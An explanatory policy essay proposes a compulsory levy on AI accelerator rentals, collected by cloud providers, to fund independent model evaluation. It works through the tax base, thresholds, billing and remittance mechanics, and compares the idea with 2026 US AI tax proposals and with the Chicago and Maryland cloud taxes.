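# Collecting a levy for AI evaluation through cloud providers

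## What the levy is and why cloud providers would collect it

An evaluation levy is a compulsory charge that pays for independent testing of AI models. It could be an excise tax, which is a tax on a particular good, service or activity that the seller often collects for the government. The tax would apply to the rental of AI chips, and it would be collected by cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power in their data centers. So far this is a design that combines parts of real tax proposals and older taxes.

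Suppose a cloud provider charges an AI developer $20 million to rent several thousand chips for a month. (All the figures here are invented.) With the levy at 0.5 percent, the provider adds $100,000 to the invoice. The developer pays $20.1 million, and the provider keeps $20 million and sends the $100,000 to a public fund. The fund hires evaluators, who have no contract with the developer, to test the developer's models and report what they find. A university laboratory with a small yearly bill would not pay the levy, because it would apply only above a threshold.

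The chips are accelerators, processors such as GPUs and TPUs that are built for the parallel arithmetic AI models need. Developers use them for training, the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and for inference, running the finished model for its users. Both can run on enormous clusters. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of cloud providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, describes data centers with tens of thousands of accelerators and explains that developers often rent because building such a facility costs so much upfront.

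Model evaluation means finding out what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers might check whether it can help someone break into a computer network, or whether it follows its safety rules when a user tries to persuade it to break them. They write tasks, run the model on them many times and judge the output, so the costs are skilled staff and additional accelerator time.

The party that owes a tax, the party that collects it and the party that bears its cost can be different. In the example, the developer owes the levy and the provider collects it, but who bears it depends on the market. The developer may raise its subscription prices, and then its users bear part of the cost. Or the provider, afraid of losing a large customer, may cut the rental price to about $19.9 million so that the total stays at $20 million. The provider then bears the levy, even though the invoice shows the developer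 paying it.

### Why the tested company should not pay the tester

When a developer hires its own outside evaluators, any that depend on it for repeat business have a reason to soften unwelcome findings, even if nobody asks them to. The developer can also choose the evaluator most likely to be lenient.

Heim and colleagues write that oversight of frontier AI, the most capable systems, often relies on what companies report about themselves, and that these reports may be unreliable because companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. This supports the worry about paid outsiders only by analogy, since it concerns self-reporting, but the incentive is much the same.

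A public fund ends evaluators' financial dependence on developers, provided that a public body picks the evaluators. To get access to the model, evaluators still need the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. The cloud provider cannot substitute for either because, according to Heim and colleagues, it cannot currently verify whether a customer ran a particular evaluation without direct access to the customer's code and data. The provider's useful role is to collect the levy.

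### The case for collecting from providers

Heim and colleagues wrote about oversight rather than tax, but most of their reasons for working through cloud providers also apply to a levy. One is that there are few providers. In 2024 they found that the most advanced AI research took place at or with the "hyperscalers", the largest data center companies, which include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A tax authority could deal with these companies and a number of specialist chip-rental firms instead of the many more businesses that train or run models. The study focuses on customers whose computing jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and there are few of these as well.

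Providers also already meter and bill their customers. Heim and colleagues note that providers have, at a minimum, billing information and can see basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Collecting a levy would require less of them than the oversight duties the study proposes. A provider has to know whom it charged and how much, but for the simplest version of the levy it doesn't need to know what the customer's model does.

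Cloud providers also have leverage over their customers. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could restrict computing access for customers who break AI rules, and compare this with airlines, which must check passengers' identities and in some cases deny boarding. The same threat would work against customers who don't pay the levy, because a developer in the middle of a training run cannot easily do without its accelerators, and finding tens of thousands of them elsewhere takes time.

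Another advantage of a levy on rented computing power is that, unlike a tax on profits, it would collect from AI companies even in a year of heavy losses. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all pay for computing power, but *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, points out that they are not profitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax.

There are so few frontier developers that the government could bill them directly, which might be simpler than going through cloud providers for the handful of companies that everyone can name. Developers, like cloud providers, keep good records. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants to tax AI companies directly, argued in The American Prospect that they already track usage because they need to know what to charge their largest customers.

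A cloud provider can report a large customer that has never announced itself as an AI developer, and the provider's invoices give the authority something to compare with the developer's own figures. How useful this information is depends on how independent the provider is of its customer. In 2024 Heim and colleagues listed OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's ties to Amazon and Google. Where a provider and a developer have shared interests, both could benefit from a low invoice.

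### Where collection could fail

A developer that owns its accelerators receives no rental invoice, so there is nothing to add the levy to. Some leading AI firms already run their own data centers, and Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not escape regulation by classing its computing as internal. A levy on rentals alone would favor companies rich enough to build their own data centers over younger ones that have to rent. Senate Democrats' plan for a data center tax includes one possible remedy, which is to calculate minimum receipts for the largest operators and users from their costs.

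A developer could also avoid the levy by renting accelerators in a country that doesn't impose it, from a provider over which the taxing government has little power. For this reason, Heim and colleagues thought their own oversight scheme depended on adoption by many countries. A levy of a fraction of a percent gives customers much less reason to move than intrusive supervision would, but on a bill of several hundred million dollars, even that is worth some effort to avoid.

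The difficulty that is hardest to see from outside is that customers use rented chips for different kinds of computing jobs, or workloads. The same cluster may train a language model one week and simulate the climate the next. Lawmakers could charge all large rentals alike, which is simple to administer but makes climate scientists pay for testing chatbots. If lawmakers exempt some work instead, someone has to distinguish the exempt workloads from the rest. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably develop ways to recognize large-scale training from data they mostly hold already, but they list customers who disguise their workloads as a remaining challenge.

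### The nearest real proposals

In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reported that nobody had introduced AI tax legislation in the US Congress. Members had introduced several bills by the end of the summer, but none is law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the Congress that opens in 2027.

The most developed plan comes from Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat and the incoming chairman of the Senate Finance Committee. In August his staff proposed taxing the gross receipts of data center operators at a "low single-digit rate" in a white paper, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). Gross receipts are everything a business takes in before subtracting costs. Draft legislation followed on October 23, and the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom,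 Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) announced it as an excise tax to fund worker assistance. The draft taxes gross receipts from data center services, according to the law firm Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026).

A survey by the law firm Mayer Brown, *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), reports that the draft leaves its rate "to be determined", with a higher rate for data centers that hyperscalers use. It also describes a white paper in which Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposes a flat 10 percent excise tax on data centers' gross revenue. That is twenty times the rate in the invented example above, and it would apply to a much wider base, since data centers also earn money from ordinary storage and web hosting.

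Casar's bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), was introduced on August 6 and would tax AI companies themselves on the use of tokens, the words or word fragments that language models process. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026), those who owe the tax would include developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, and sellers of access to them. Fortune (2026) reports that the rate would rise automatically if unemployment climbed. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* adds that the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration and for jobs programs in fields from childcare to housing construction.

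The closest proposal to this method of collection comes from an academic paper, *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a token tax, a percentage markup on the tokens that an AI company bills. At 10 percent, the paper's example rate, the tax on a dollar of billed tokens would be ten cents. Companies below a revenue threshold would owe nothing. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. The cloud provider that runs the AI company's model would gather data on the billed tokens, calculate the tax and report it to the government.

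Most of the difficulty in that scheme is in counting tokens. The AI company controls the software that cuts text into tokens, and it could report a lower count to the tax authority than to its customers. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose that the cloud provider first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that fails, the provider would charge a standard amount based on average use for that type of model. As a last resort, the company would have to show third-party auditors how the model generated its output. Irwin and colleagues concede that the outside check and the standard charge are both unsolved research problems, so for now the tax would need the intrusive audit.

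Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, doubts that anyone can define a token. He told Bloomberg Government that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble".

A levy on accelerator rental does not require counting tokens, because it is charged on the price of something the collecting provider itself sells. The drawback is that it is less closely tied to what the AI produces. Irwin and colleagues raise this objection to a tax on floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that chips perform. If a developer finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations, the tax halves, although the output displaces as much human work as before. That is a serious defect in a tax meant to make up for lost taxes on wages. It matters less for a levy meant to pay for testing, because the cost of testing does not depend on the value of a chatbot's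 answers.

| Proposal | What it taxes | Who owes it | Rate | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's draft bill | Gross receipts from data center services | Data center operators | To be determined; higher for data centers that hyperscalers use | Worker assistance |
| Gallego's white paper | Data center gross revenue | By implication, the business earning the revenue | 10 percent | None given in the Mayer Brown survey |
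| Casar's bill | Use of AI tokens | Developers of foundation models and sellers of access to them | Tied to the unemployment rate | Trust fund for jobs programs |
| Token tax of Irwin and colleagues | Billed tokens, final consumption only | AI companies above a revenue threshold | Not set; 10 percent as an example | Government revenue, with no share set aside for evaluation |

None of these four, as the sources describe them, reserves money for AI evaluation. The other 2026 proposals also have different purposes. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, would charge data centers one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. She expects this to raise $1.76 billion a year, which Leddy reports could go to public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup and infrastructure. Senator Bernie Sanders would distribute the money from his AI wealth fund directly to Americans or as Congress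 decides. Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, wanted a token tax to finance a sovereign wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has suggested that AI firms pay into a fund for workers.

Ramzanali's list of 34 taxes includes a cloud computing tax, which would have a similar tax base, but none of the 34 is called an evaluation levy. A bill or consultation reply missing from the list may propose one.

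The revenue could still have gone to evaluation when Wyden's staff asked for comments, due August 31, on how to spend it. They said only that the senator saw helping people harmed by AI's economic effects as a priority. The October announcement then tied the excise to worker assistance, so money for evaluation would now have to come out of the funds for that assistance or from a separate charge.

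In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, the economists Gordon and Patel object that lawmakers jumped to the question of which tax to levy before saying what they were trying to accomplish. A separate evaluation levy would at least have a clear purpose, which is to cover the cost of a year of independent testing.

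## Defining the taxable rental and the size threshold

A levy's base is the quantity its rate is applied to. Lawmakers could use the amount a customer pays to rent accelerators, the hours it rents them, or those hours weighted by the chips' performance. The choice matters most when prices change or a new generation of chips arrives.

### Money, hours or performance

An accelerator-hour is one chip rented for one hour, so 1,000 chips rented for a year (8,760 hours) come to 8.76 million accelerator-hours. The law would set a charge for each accelerator-hour, perhaps one cent.

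Performance-weighted hours are chip-hours multiplied by the chip's total processing performance (TPP), a measure from US export rules. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a data center accelerator from 2022, has a TPP of roughly 16,000. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) point out that providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into total operations.

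A hypothetical customer that rents 1,000 chips all year at $3 an hour pays $26.3 million. The table shows how each base changes with a price cut and with a move to newer chips.

| Change | Money paid | Accelerator-hours | Performance-weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price falls from $3 to $2 an hour | Down 33 percent | No change | No change |
| The customer switches to 500 new chips at $5 an hour, each 2.5 times as powerful | Down 17 percent | Down 50 percent | Up 25 percent |

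An hourly charge works poorly when chips improve. In the example, the customer ends up with more computing power and owes half as much. The charge also takes a larger share of the price of older chips. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, the specialist rental firm Nebius set its on-demand price from October 1 at $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $9.50 for the newer B300. A charge of one cent an hour would be 0.22 percent of the H100 price and 0.11 percent of the B300 price, so the customer with the newer chips would pay about half the rate.

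Performance weighting removes that problem but slowly raises the tax. Chips deliver more performance per dollar with each generation, so a customer with a constant budget would owe more every few years, and more customers would cross any fixed performance threshold. Egan and Heim expected this for their own scheme, which would have providers verify the identity of very large customers, and they wanted government and industry to review its threshold regularly. TPP also doesn't measure everything customers pay for. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, and Nebius charges $5.40 an hour for it, 20 percent more than for the H100.

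The weakness of a money base is that rental prices swing without changing what it costs to test a model. An index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* put the H100 at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. Prices can also rise, so planning for a steady decline would be a mistake. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rental prices had risen since January 2026 by 35 percent for the H100 and 160 percent for the H200, as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports. The B300 rose from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell to $7.19 a few weeks later, according to index figures in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

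Money is still the best of the three bases. The collecting provider already has the figure, and market prices reflect the differences between old and new chips, including memory and other features that TPP misses. Lawmakers can correct for price swings by revising the rate or the threshold. With a performance base, they would have to keep an official rating for every accelerator on the market, including those that Google and Amazon design for their own clouds.

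A money base does need a definition of which chips count as accelerators, and a performance test is useful for this. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), one test that US export rules use for an advanced chip is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. An H100's TPP is more than three times that. Ordinary chips will eventually reach 4,800, so the government would have to raise the figure from time to time.

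### Contracts without a clean rental price

Compute Desk (2026), which publishes rental price indexes, says that most computing power is rented through privately negotiated deals for bulk, reserved capacity. The parties can word these deals almost any way they like, and a levy would give them a reason to attribute little of the price to accelerator rental.

The simplest case is a bundle, in which a provider may sell accelerators, storage and technical support for a single price. If only the accelerators count toward the taxable rental, both sides gain from a contract that prices them low and the storage high. A workable rule would split the total in proportion to what each part would cost separately. If the accelerators would cost $8 million and the storage and support $2 million, 80 percent of the bundle's price counts, so a bundle discounted to $9 million has a taxable rental of $7.2 million.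 Electricity, cooling, the network inside the cluster and the ordinary processors that feed the accelerators should all count as part of the rental, because the accelerators cannot run without them and providers would otherwise start to itemize them.

A customer that reserves capacity pays for it even if the chips sit idle. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks rental terms from on-demand to five years, and according to the firm's price tables, longer contracts typically require about a quarter of the money in advance. Counting the full price of the reservation, along with any cancellation fee, is simpler than counting only the hours the customer uses. Idle chips train nothing, which is a reason to exclude unused hours, but the provider would then have to prove how busy each chip was, and a chip waiting for its next job is hard to tell from an abandoned one.

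The rule should also spread that price over the period when the chips are available, whatever the payment schedule. If the rule counted cash payments instead, a customer that used $24 million of capacity in one year but paid in three yearly installments of $8 million would stay below a $10 million threshold every year. Spreading the price also protects customers that pay early. A customer that rents $9 million of capacity a year for three years should stay below the threshold, even if a large advance payment brings its first-year payments above $10 million.

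Customers with spare capacity often try to sublet it. After the United States tightened its export rules in November, data centers in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers were trying to sell their excess capacity to American buyers, the head of an exchange startup told Bloomberg (carried by The Business Times). A levy on every rental in such a chain would tax the same hour of computing two or three times. To avoid this, the rule could count only what is paid by the customer that runs its own work on the chips. If a company rents a cluster for $100 million and sublets it to that customer for $120 million, the taxable amount is $120 million, and the company in the middle collects the levy.

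Customers can now also hedge their rental costs with futures contracts, based on Compute Desk's indexes, that pay out when rental prices rise. The rule should ignore these payouts. They may offset part of a developer's bill, but they do not change what the provider charged for the chips.

Payment in credits or shares is more difficult. A cloud provider that invests in a developer may supply part of the investment as credits for computing time, or accept shares instead of cash. Senate Democrats' white paper lists sales to a company that the seller partly owns among the arrangements that make gross receipts hard to calculate. A private company's shares have no reliable price, so the rule should value the accelerators instead. If the provider rents similar capacity to unrelated customers for $36 million, the rental counts as $36 million, even if the two parties say the shares were worth $20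 million. Credits that a developer buys in advance would count when the developer spends them. The rule could treat free credits meant to attract new customers as a discount if the provider gets nothing in return.

If there are no unrelated customers to compare with, the tax authority could use published prices. S&P Global Energy has started to publish 16 daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips. They cover on-demand rental and cheaper rental that the provider can interrupt, so they are a poor match for a large reserved cluster. Compute Desk's indexes come from reserved deals and are a closer match, although they too cover only Nvidia chips. For Google's and Amazon's own accelerators, the authority would need to use the provider's other contracts or calculate a value from costs.

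A lease of a whole building is ordinary real estate if the tenant brings its own accelerators and the landlord provides only space, power and cooling. If the accelerators come with the building, the lease is accelerator rental, whatever the contract calls it. The Senate white paper gives the example of a hyperscaler that promises, before construction begins, to lease all the servers and storage in a data center for many years.

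The parties could try to separate the building from the chips by leasing each from a different company. A workable rule would count the chip lease even if the lessor is a bank or an equipment-leasing company that does not call itself a cloud provider. The rule would also need a test for leases that are really purchases. If the tenant can keep the chips for a token sum when the lease ends, it has bought them on credit, and the installments should fall under the rules for clusters that developers own.

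Model access sold by the token should not count toward the buyer's total, because the buyer never rents a chip. The developer that rents accelerators to run the model already has that rental in its own total, so counting the token bill would tax the same computing twice. But a buyer that pays for a dedicated cluster and can load any model it likes is renting accelerators, even if its invoice is in tokens.

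When the cloud provider runs the model on its own chips and pays the developer a share of the token sales, no one pays rental, so a levy on rental would miss even a very popular model. The rule would have to assign a value to the accelerators that serve the model and attribute that value to the developer. S&P Global Energy publishes its assessments both per chip-hour and per million tokens of output, which gives only a rough starting point because a large model needs much more computing per token than a small one.

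### Where the levy starts

Suppose, as an illustration with invented figures, that the levy is 0.2 percent of accelerator rental above $10 million a year for each customer group, meaning all customers under common ownership or control. (This is a lower rate than in the earlier invoice example.) For any group over the threshold:

levy = 0.002 × (yearly rental − $10 million)

A group that spends $40 million owes $60,000 on the $30 million above the threshold. A group that spends $10 million or less owes nothing.

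Lawmakers could instead tax the whole bill of any group that crosses the threshold. The $40 million group would then owe $80,000. But a group spending $9.9 million would owe nothing and a group spending $10.1 million would owe $20,200, so the second group would have good reason to delay some of its rental until January. If only spending above the threshold were taxed, that group would owe $200 and have almost nothing to gain by waiting.

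The one practical advantage of the whole-bill version is that it is easier to administer. Once a provider knows that a customer is over the threshold, it can add 0.2 percent to every invoice and stop tracking the customer's total. If the first $10 million is exempt instead, someone has to decide which invoices the exemption covers when a customer has several providers. I don't think this advantage justifies the jump in the levy at the threshold.

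### What 12 million TPP costs to rent

Governments that regulate computing power tend to set thresholds in units of performance, which are hard to compare with a sum of money. A US export rule from November 2026 applies above 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains aggregate TPP as the sum of the TPP of all the advanced chips and equipment in a group. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

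Renting 750 chips for a year takes 750 × 8,760, or 6.57 million, accelerator-hours. The cost depends on the price used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed H100 rentals at specialist firms, at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, and a median advertised price of $3.53. It notes that the two figures come from different data and are not directly comparable. Nebius' list price is $4.50.

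| H100 price per hour | Yearly rental of 750 chips | Levy in the illustration | H100s that $10 million rents for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (completed rentals) | $18.0 million | $16,000 | 417 |
| $3.53 (advertised median) | $23.2 million | $26,400 | 323 |
| $4.50 (Nebius list price) | $29.6 million | $39,100 | 254 |

For a large customer, the $18 million figure is probably the closest, because the index of completed rentals gives more weight to high-volume deals. But the amount depends heavily on the date. At SemiAnalysis' 2023 price of $6.62, the same 750 chips would have cost $43.5 million a year and the levy would have been $67,000. At the March 2026 price of $2.80, the rental is $18.4 million and the levy $16,800. The price fell by 58 percent but the levy fell by 75 percent, because the threshold stayed at $10 million while the rental bill fell. Lawmakers could tie the threshold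 to a price index to prevent this, but prices for one chip vary so widely within a single month that the choice of index would itself become a subject of lobbying.

The two thresholds also measure different things, since 12 million TPP is an amount of computing power available at one moment and $18 million is a year's spending. A customer that rents 750 H100s for a single month reaches 12 million TPP but pays only about $1.5 million. A developer that rents 9,000 of them for one month pays $18 million, the same as a customer that keeps 750 all year, although for that month it has twelve times the computing power. An annual spending threshold is a reasonable way to share out a cost, but it would be a poor way to detect a sudden large training run.

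By either measure, $10 million is low. It pays for a few hundred H100s, while the largest developers use clusters of tens of thousands. Egan and Heim suggested starting their identity checks at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which they estimated cost $50 million, so that only a handful of models would qualify. A $10 million threshold would probably tax many companies whose models no evaluator plans to test. If lawmakers raised it to $50 million, those companies would be exempt and each remaining payer would owe $80,000 less.

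### Adding up one customer's bills

Developers often rent from several providers, if only because no single one has enough chips free. Suppose the group that spends $40 million pays $18 million to one provider, $14 million to another and $8 million to a third. If each provider applies the $10 million threshold to its own invoices, they charge $16,000, $8,000 and nothing, for a total of $24,000 instead of $60,000. If the group paid $10 million to each of four providers, it would owe nothing.

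Banks have long dealt with customers who do this on purpose. Egan and Heim describe how, after US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, people began to split their money across accounts and days. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try the same with computing power. They think many providers already check whether several of their accounts belong to one customer, in order to enforce their terms of service, but a provider cannot see what that customer spends with other providers.

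Providers could share customer information with each other, but they are competitors, and Egan and Heim note that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges. A levy would need even more sensitive information than their scheme, since it depends on how much each customer pays. Each customer knows its own total but has a reason to understate it. That leaves the tax authority, which can add up reports from all the providers.

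This works only if providers also report customers whose bills are far below the threshold. If they reported only customers above $10 million, the group with four equal bills would go undetected. If reporting started at $1 million, the group would need more than 40 providers to hide $40 million of rental. That many providers may exist, since the startup behind the B300 prices says it tracks more than 200 data center companies. But a developer that needs thousands of tightly connected chips for one training run cannot split them among that many providers.

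## Billing, collecting and remitting the levy

The United States already has taxes that sellers collect from their customers on ordinary bills. Telephone customers pay 3 percent on local service, and air passengers pay 7.5 percent on most domestic fares. The customer owes the tax, but according to the IRS's *Publication 510 (12/2025), Excise Taxes* (2025), the business that receives the payment normally collects it, files the returns and pays the government.

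An evaluation levy could copy most of this procedure. The examples below use the same invented rate of 0.2 percent on a customer group's yearly accelerator rental above $10 million. The group again spends $40 million, but now with only two providers, paying $25 million to Provider A and $15 million to Provider B.

### One billing cycle

Before it bills anyone, Provider A registers with the tax authority. The IRS already requires refiners, pipeline operators and others in the fuel business to register, and a company that fails to do so faces a penalty of $10,000 plus $1,000 for each further day. A levy would need a similar rule, because an unregistered provider could rent to customers without charging the levy.

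Each month, Provider A meters the accelerators the customer has reserved and calculates the taxable rental. It excludes other taxes on the same bill, as telephone companies do with separately stated state and local sales taxes. Otherwise, a customer with $2 million of rental and a 15 percent city tax would pay the levy on $2.3 million.

The telephone tax has a gap that a levy should avoid. A plan that combines local and long-distance calls is exempt if it doesn't state the local charge separately. Under the same rule, a cloud provider could escape the levy by quoting one price for accelerators and storage. The IRS is stricter about flights. If a customer pays a single amount to fly both people and cargo, which are taxed at different rates, the payment must be divided reasonably, with records to support the division. This is close to the proportional split a levy needs for bundles.

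Provider A then applies the threshold to the running total for the year. At about $2.08 million a month, the total passes $10 million in May. The invoices for January to April include no levy, the May invoice includes $833, and each later invoice includes $4,167, for a total of $30,000. The levy should have its own line on the invoice so the customer can check it and the authority can trace it.

When the customer pays, Provider A holds the levy for the government. Telephone companies and airlines generally must deposit the taxes they collect from customers twice a month, and they can base the deposits on the amounts they bill instead of waiting for customers to pay. Under that method, the IRS treats tax billed on June 10 as collected in the first week of July, and the deposit is due three banking days after July 7. The company reports the tax on the quarterly return due October 31.

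A public fund that plans its testing a year ahead doesn't need money twice a month. Quarterly payments would be simpler, though more of the levy would be at risk if a provider went bankrupt. The IRS generally waives deposits when a business owes $2,500 or less for the quarter. At 0.2 percent, that is the levy on $1.25 million of taxable rental. Lawmakers could set a much higher limit for the levy and require frequent deposits only from the largest collectors.

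Some invoices will be wrong. Suppose Provider A finds in September that it counted $500,000 of storage as accelerator rental in June and overcharged the customer $1,000. Under the IRS's rules for telephone and air taxes, a collector can claim a refund only if it has repaid the customer or has the customer's consent, which prevents it from keeping the money. The customer can also claim the refund directly. If the IRS rejects the claim, the dispute can go to court, but only after someone has paid the tax.

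### Sharing one exemption between two providers

Provider B bills $1.25 million a month, so its own total reaches $10 million at the end of August. It charges $10,000 in levy over the rest of the year. Together the two providers collect only $40,000 of the $60,000 the group owes, because each has exempted the first $10 million it billed.

One fix is withholding, in which both providers charge 0.2 percent from the first dollar and collect $80,000. After the year ends, the group shows the authority that it has used only one exemption and gets $20,000 back. The government already has the money, so the group has a strong reason to file.

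Withholding also takes money from customers who owe nothing. A laboratory that rents $50,000 of accelerators would pay $100 and might spend more than that to claim it back. A provider could avoid most of these small claims by waiting until a customer's yearly rental with it passes $1 million, then adding $2,000 to the next invoice to cover the levy on the first million.

The alternative is a year-end return. Both providers apply the exemption as before, and the group declares its full $40 million and pays the missing $20,000 itself. Small customers pay nothing and need no refund. But the customer who owes the levy holds the money and has a reason not to file. The authority would have to compare returns with the providers' reports and pursue groups that understate their rental. If the group had four equal bills, as in the earlier example, all $60,000 would depend on its return.

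A certificate in which the group names one provider to apply the exemption could avoid most of these problems. All its other providers would charge the levy from the first dollar of spending.

| Method | Provider A collects | Provider B collects | Settled after year-end | Total levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each provider applies the exemption | $30,000 | $10,000 | Nothing | $40,000 |
| Withholding from the first dollar | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 refund | $60,000 |
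| Year-end return by the customer | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 payment | $60,000 |
| Certificate naming Provider A | $30,000 | $30,000 | Nothing | $60,000 |

The telephone tax uses certificates for customers such as nonprofit hospitals and schools, which file one with the telephone company and don't have to renew it each year. A levy customer with a single provider could also file once. The authority would still need reports from every provider, to catch groups that give certificates to two of them, and identity checks, to know which companies belong to a group. A group that names a provider it barely uses would leave part of its exemption unused and have to claim a refund. Even so, the certificate is probably the best of the three fixes, because in most years neither side would owe the other anything.

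### Customers who refuse to pay and providers who keep the money

If a customer pays for telephone service or a ticket but refuses to pay the tax, the Treasury regulation *Collected Excise Taxes; Duties of Collector* (IRS, 2005) requires the collector to send the IRS a report. The report must give the customer's name and address, the type of service, the amount paid for it and the date. A collector that pays tax based on its bills can't deduct the refused amount from its account until it has made the report.

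Other taxes put more of the risk on the seller. If a tanning salon fails to collect the 10 percent federal tax on indoor tanning, for whatever reason, the salon owes the tax itself. An airline also becomes liable for the tax on a ticket if the passenger doesn't pay it with the fare.

For an evaluation levy, the telephone rule seems fairer. Provider A is unlikely to cut off a customer worth $2 million a month over an unpaid levy of $4,167, and if it were liable, it would probably pay the levy itself and not report the customer. A report lets the authority pursue a large customer whose identity it knows. The law could allow the authority to order the provider to suspend service if the customer still refuses to pay.

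The levy should be due only on rental payments the provider receives. If a customer doesn't pay its bill, a provider that has already sent the levy on should get it back. A partial payment could be split between rental and levy in proportion to the amounts owed. For example, if a customer owes $2 million in rental and $4,000 in levy but pays only $1.5 million, about $2,994 of the payment would be levy.

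The penalties are much harsher for a collector that keeps the tax. Anyone responsible for collecting telephone or air taxes and paying them over who willfully fails to do so can owe a penalty equal to the full amount. The IRS can impose it personally on officers, employees, accountants or board members, and also on another company that controls the money. Using the money to pay other business expenses first counts as willful. Under the same rule, if a chip-rental firm short of cash spent $300,000 of collected levy on electricity, the executive who approved the payment could owe $300,000.

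A customer that has paid the levy to its provider should not have to pay it again if the provider fails before remitting it. The authority would then bear the loss, so it has good reason to ask financially weak providers for more frequent deposits.

### Resellers and double charging

The tax rules for travel agencies are a useful guide to who should collect the levy when there is an intermediary between the provider and the customer. An agency that charters a plane and sells tours on it as an independent broker collects the tax and files the returns. An agency that sells as the airline's agent collects the tax and passes it to the airline, which files the returns. Someone who is independent of the airline and acts for the passenger does not have to collect the tax.

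The same distinctions would work for accelerators. A company that buys capacity and rents it out at its own price is a collecting provider. A marketplace that sells on behalf of a cloud provider passes the levy back to that provider, and a consultant who negotiates for the customer collects nothing.

In the earlier example, a company rents a cluster for $100 million and sublets it for $120 million. The levy on the final payment is $220,000. The company could give the cloud provider a resale certificate so that the provider doesn't charge another $180,000 on the first rental. The provider would still report the $100 million, and the authority would expect the company's return to account for it. If the company kept part of the cluster for its own work, the certificate would cover only the part it sublet.

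Maryland's 3 percent tax on data and information technology services has a rule of this kind. The Comptroller of Maryland's *Technical Bulletin No. 56* (2025) explains that a web hosting company can buy cloud storage tax-free if it resells the storage in the same form. If the company uses the storage to provide some other service, it pays the tax.

A shell company could abuse a resale certificate by issuing one, collecting the levy from its customers and disappearing without remitting it. Only registered resellers should be able to issue certificates, and providers should have to check the registration number before accepting one, as Maryland sellers do for another type of certificate.

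### The cloud taxes in Chicago and Maryland

Chicago taxes cloud computing as a kind of lease. Its personal property lease transaction tax applies to "nonpossessory computer leases", in which the customer uses a computer without taking possession of it. The wording has been in the city's ordinance since 1994, according to the National Law Review. The tax now covers cloud software and cloud infrastructure, and the rate rose from 11 to 15 percent on January 1, 2026, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). Ten years earlier, Chicago taxed cloud products at a reduced rate of 5.25 percent, according to the tax software company Avalara's *Chicago's Lease Transaction Tax broadened* (2016). The customer owes the tax, as with the tax on air tickets.

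Chicago's mayor originally proposed raising the city's cloud tax to 14 percent. The Illinois Policy Institute's *Using Microsoft, Salesforce, ChatGPT will cost more under Johnson’s Cloud Tax*, which criticized the plan, put the expected revenue at $1.1 billion, including $333 million from the increase.

Chicago's lease tax depends on where the customer uses the service. The accounting firm KPMG (2024) explains that the tax applies both to property leased in the city and to property leased elsewhere but used in the city. A company with engineers in Chicago could therefore owe the tax on servers in another state. The City of Chicago's *Personal Property Lease Transaction Tax (7550)* page lists an affidavit for dividing up the use of computer leases, re-lease certificates, and an exemption for small new businesses.

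Maryland's tax began on July 1, 2025. The state's list of taxable services includes infrastructure as a service, which means rented computing hardware, and "computer time rental", so it would be hard to argue that renting accelerators is not taxable. Nonprofits such as charities and schools can get an exemption certificate. Cloud computing sold to qualified cybersecurity businesses is also exempt. Sales between affiliated companies are taxable, even at cost.

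A customer that uses a service both inside and outside Maryland can give the seller a multiple points of use certificate. The customer then calculates the Maryland share and pays the tax itself. Maryland suggests apportioning use by the number of employees or software licenses in each place, but accepts other reasonable methods. Neither measure suits a training run in which a dozen engineers direct thousands of accelerators in another state. A national levy would not need to divide rental charges among states, but it would raise the same question about customers and data centers abroad.

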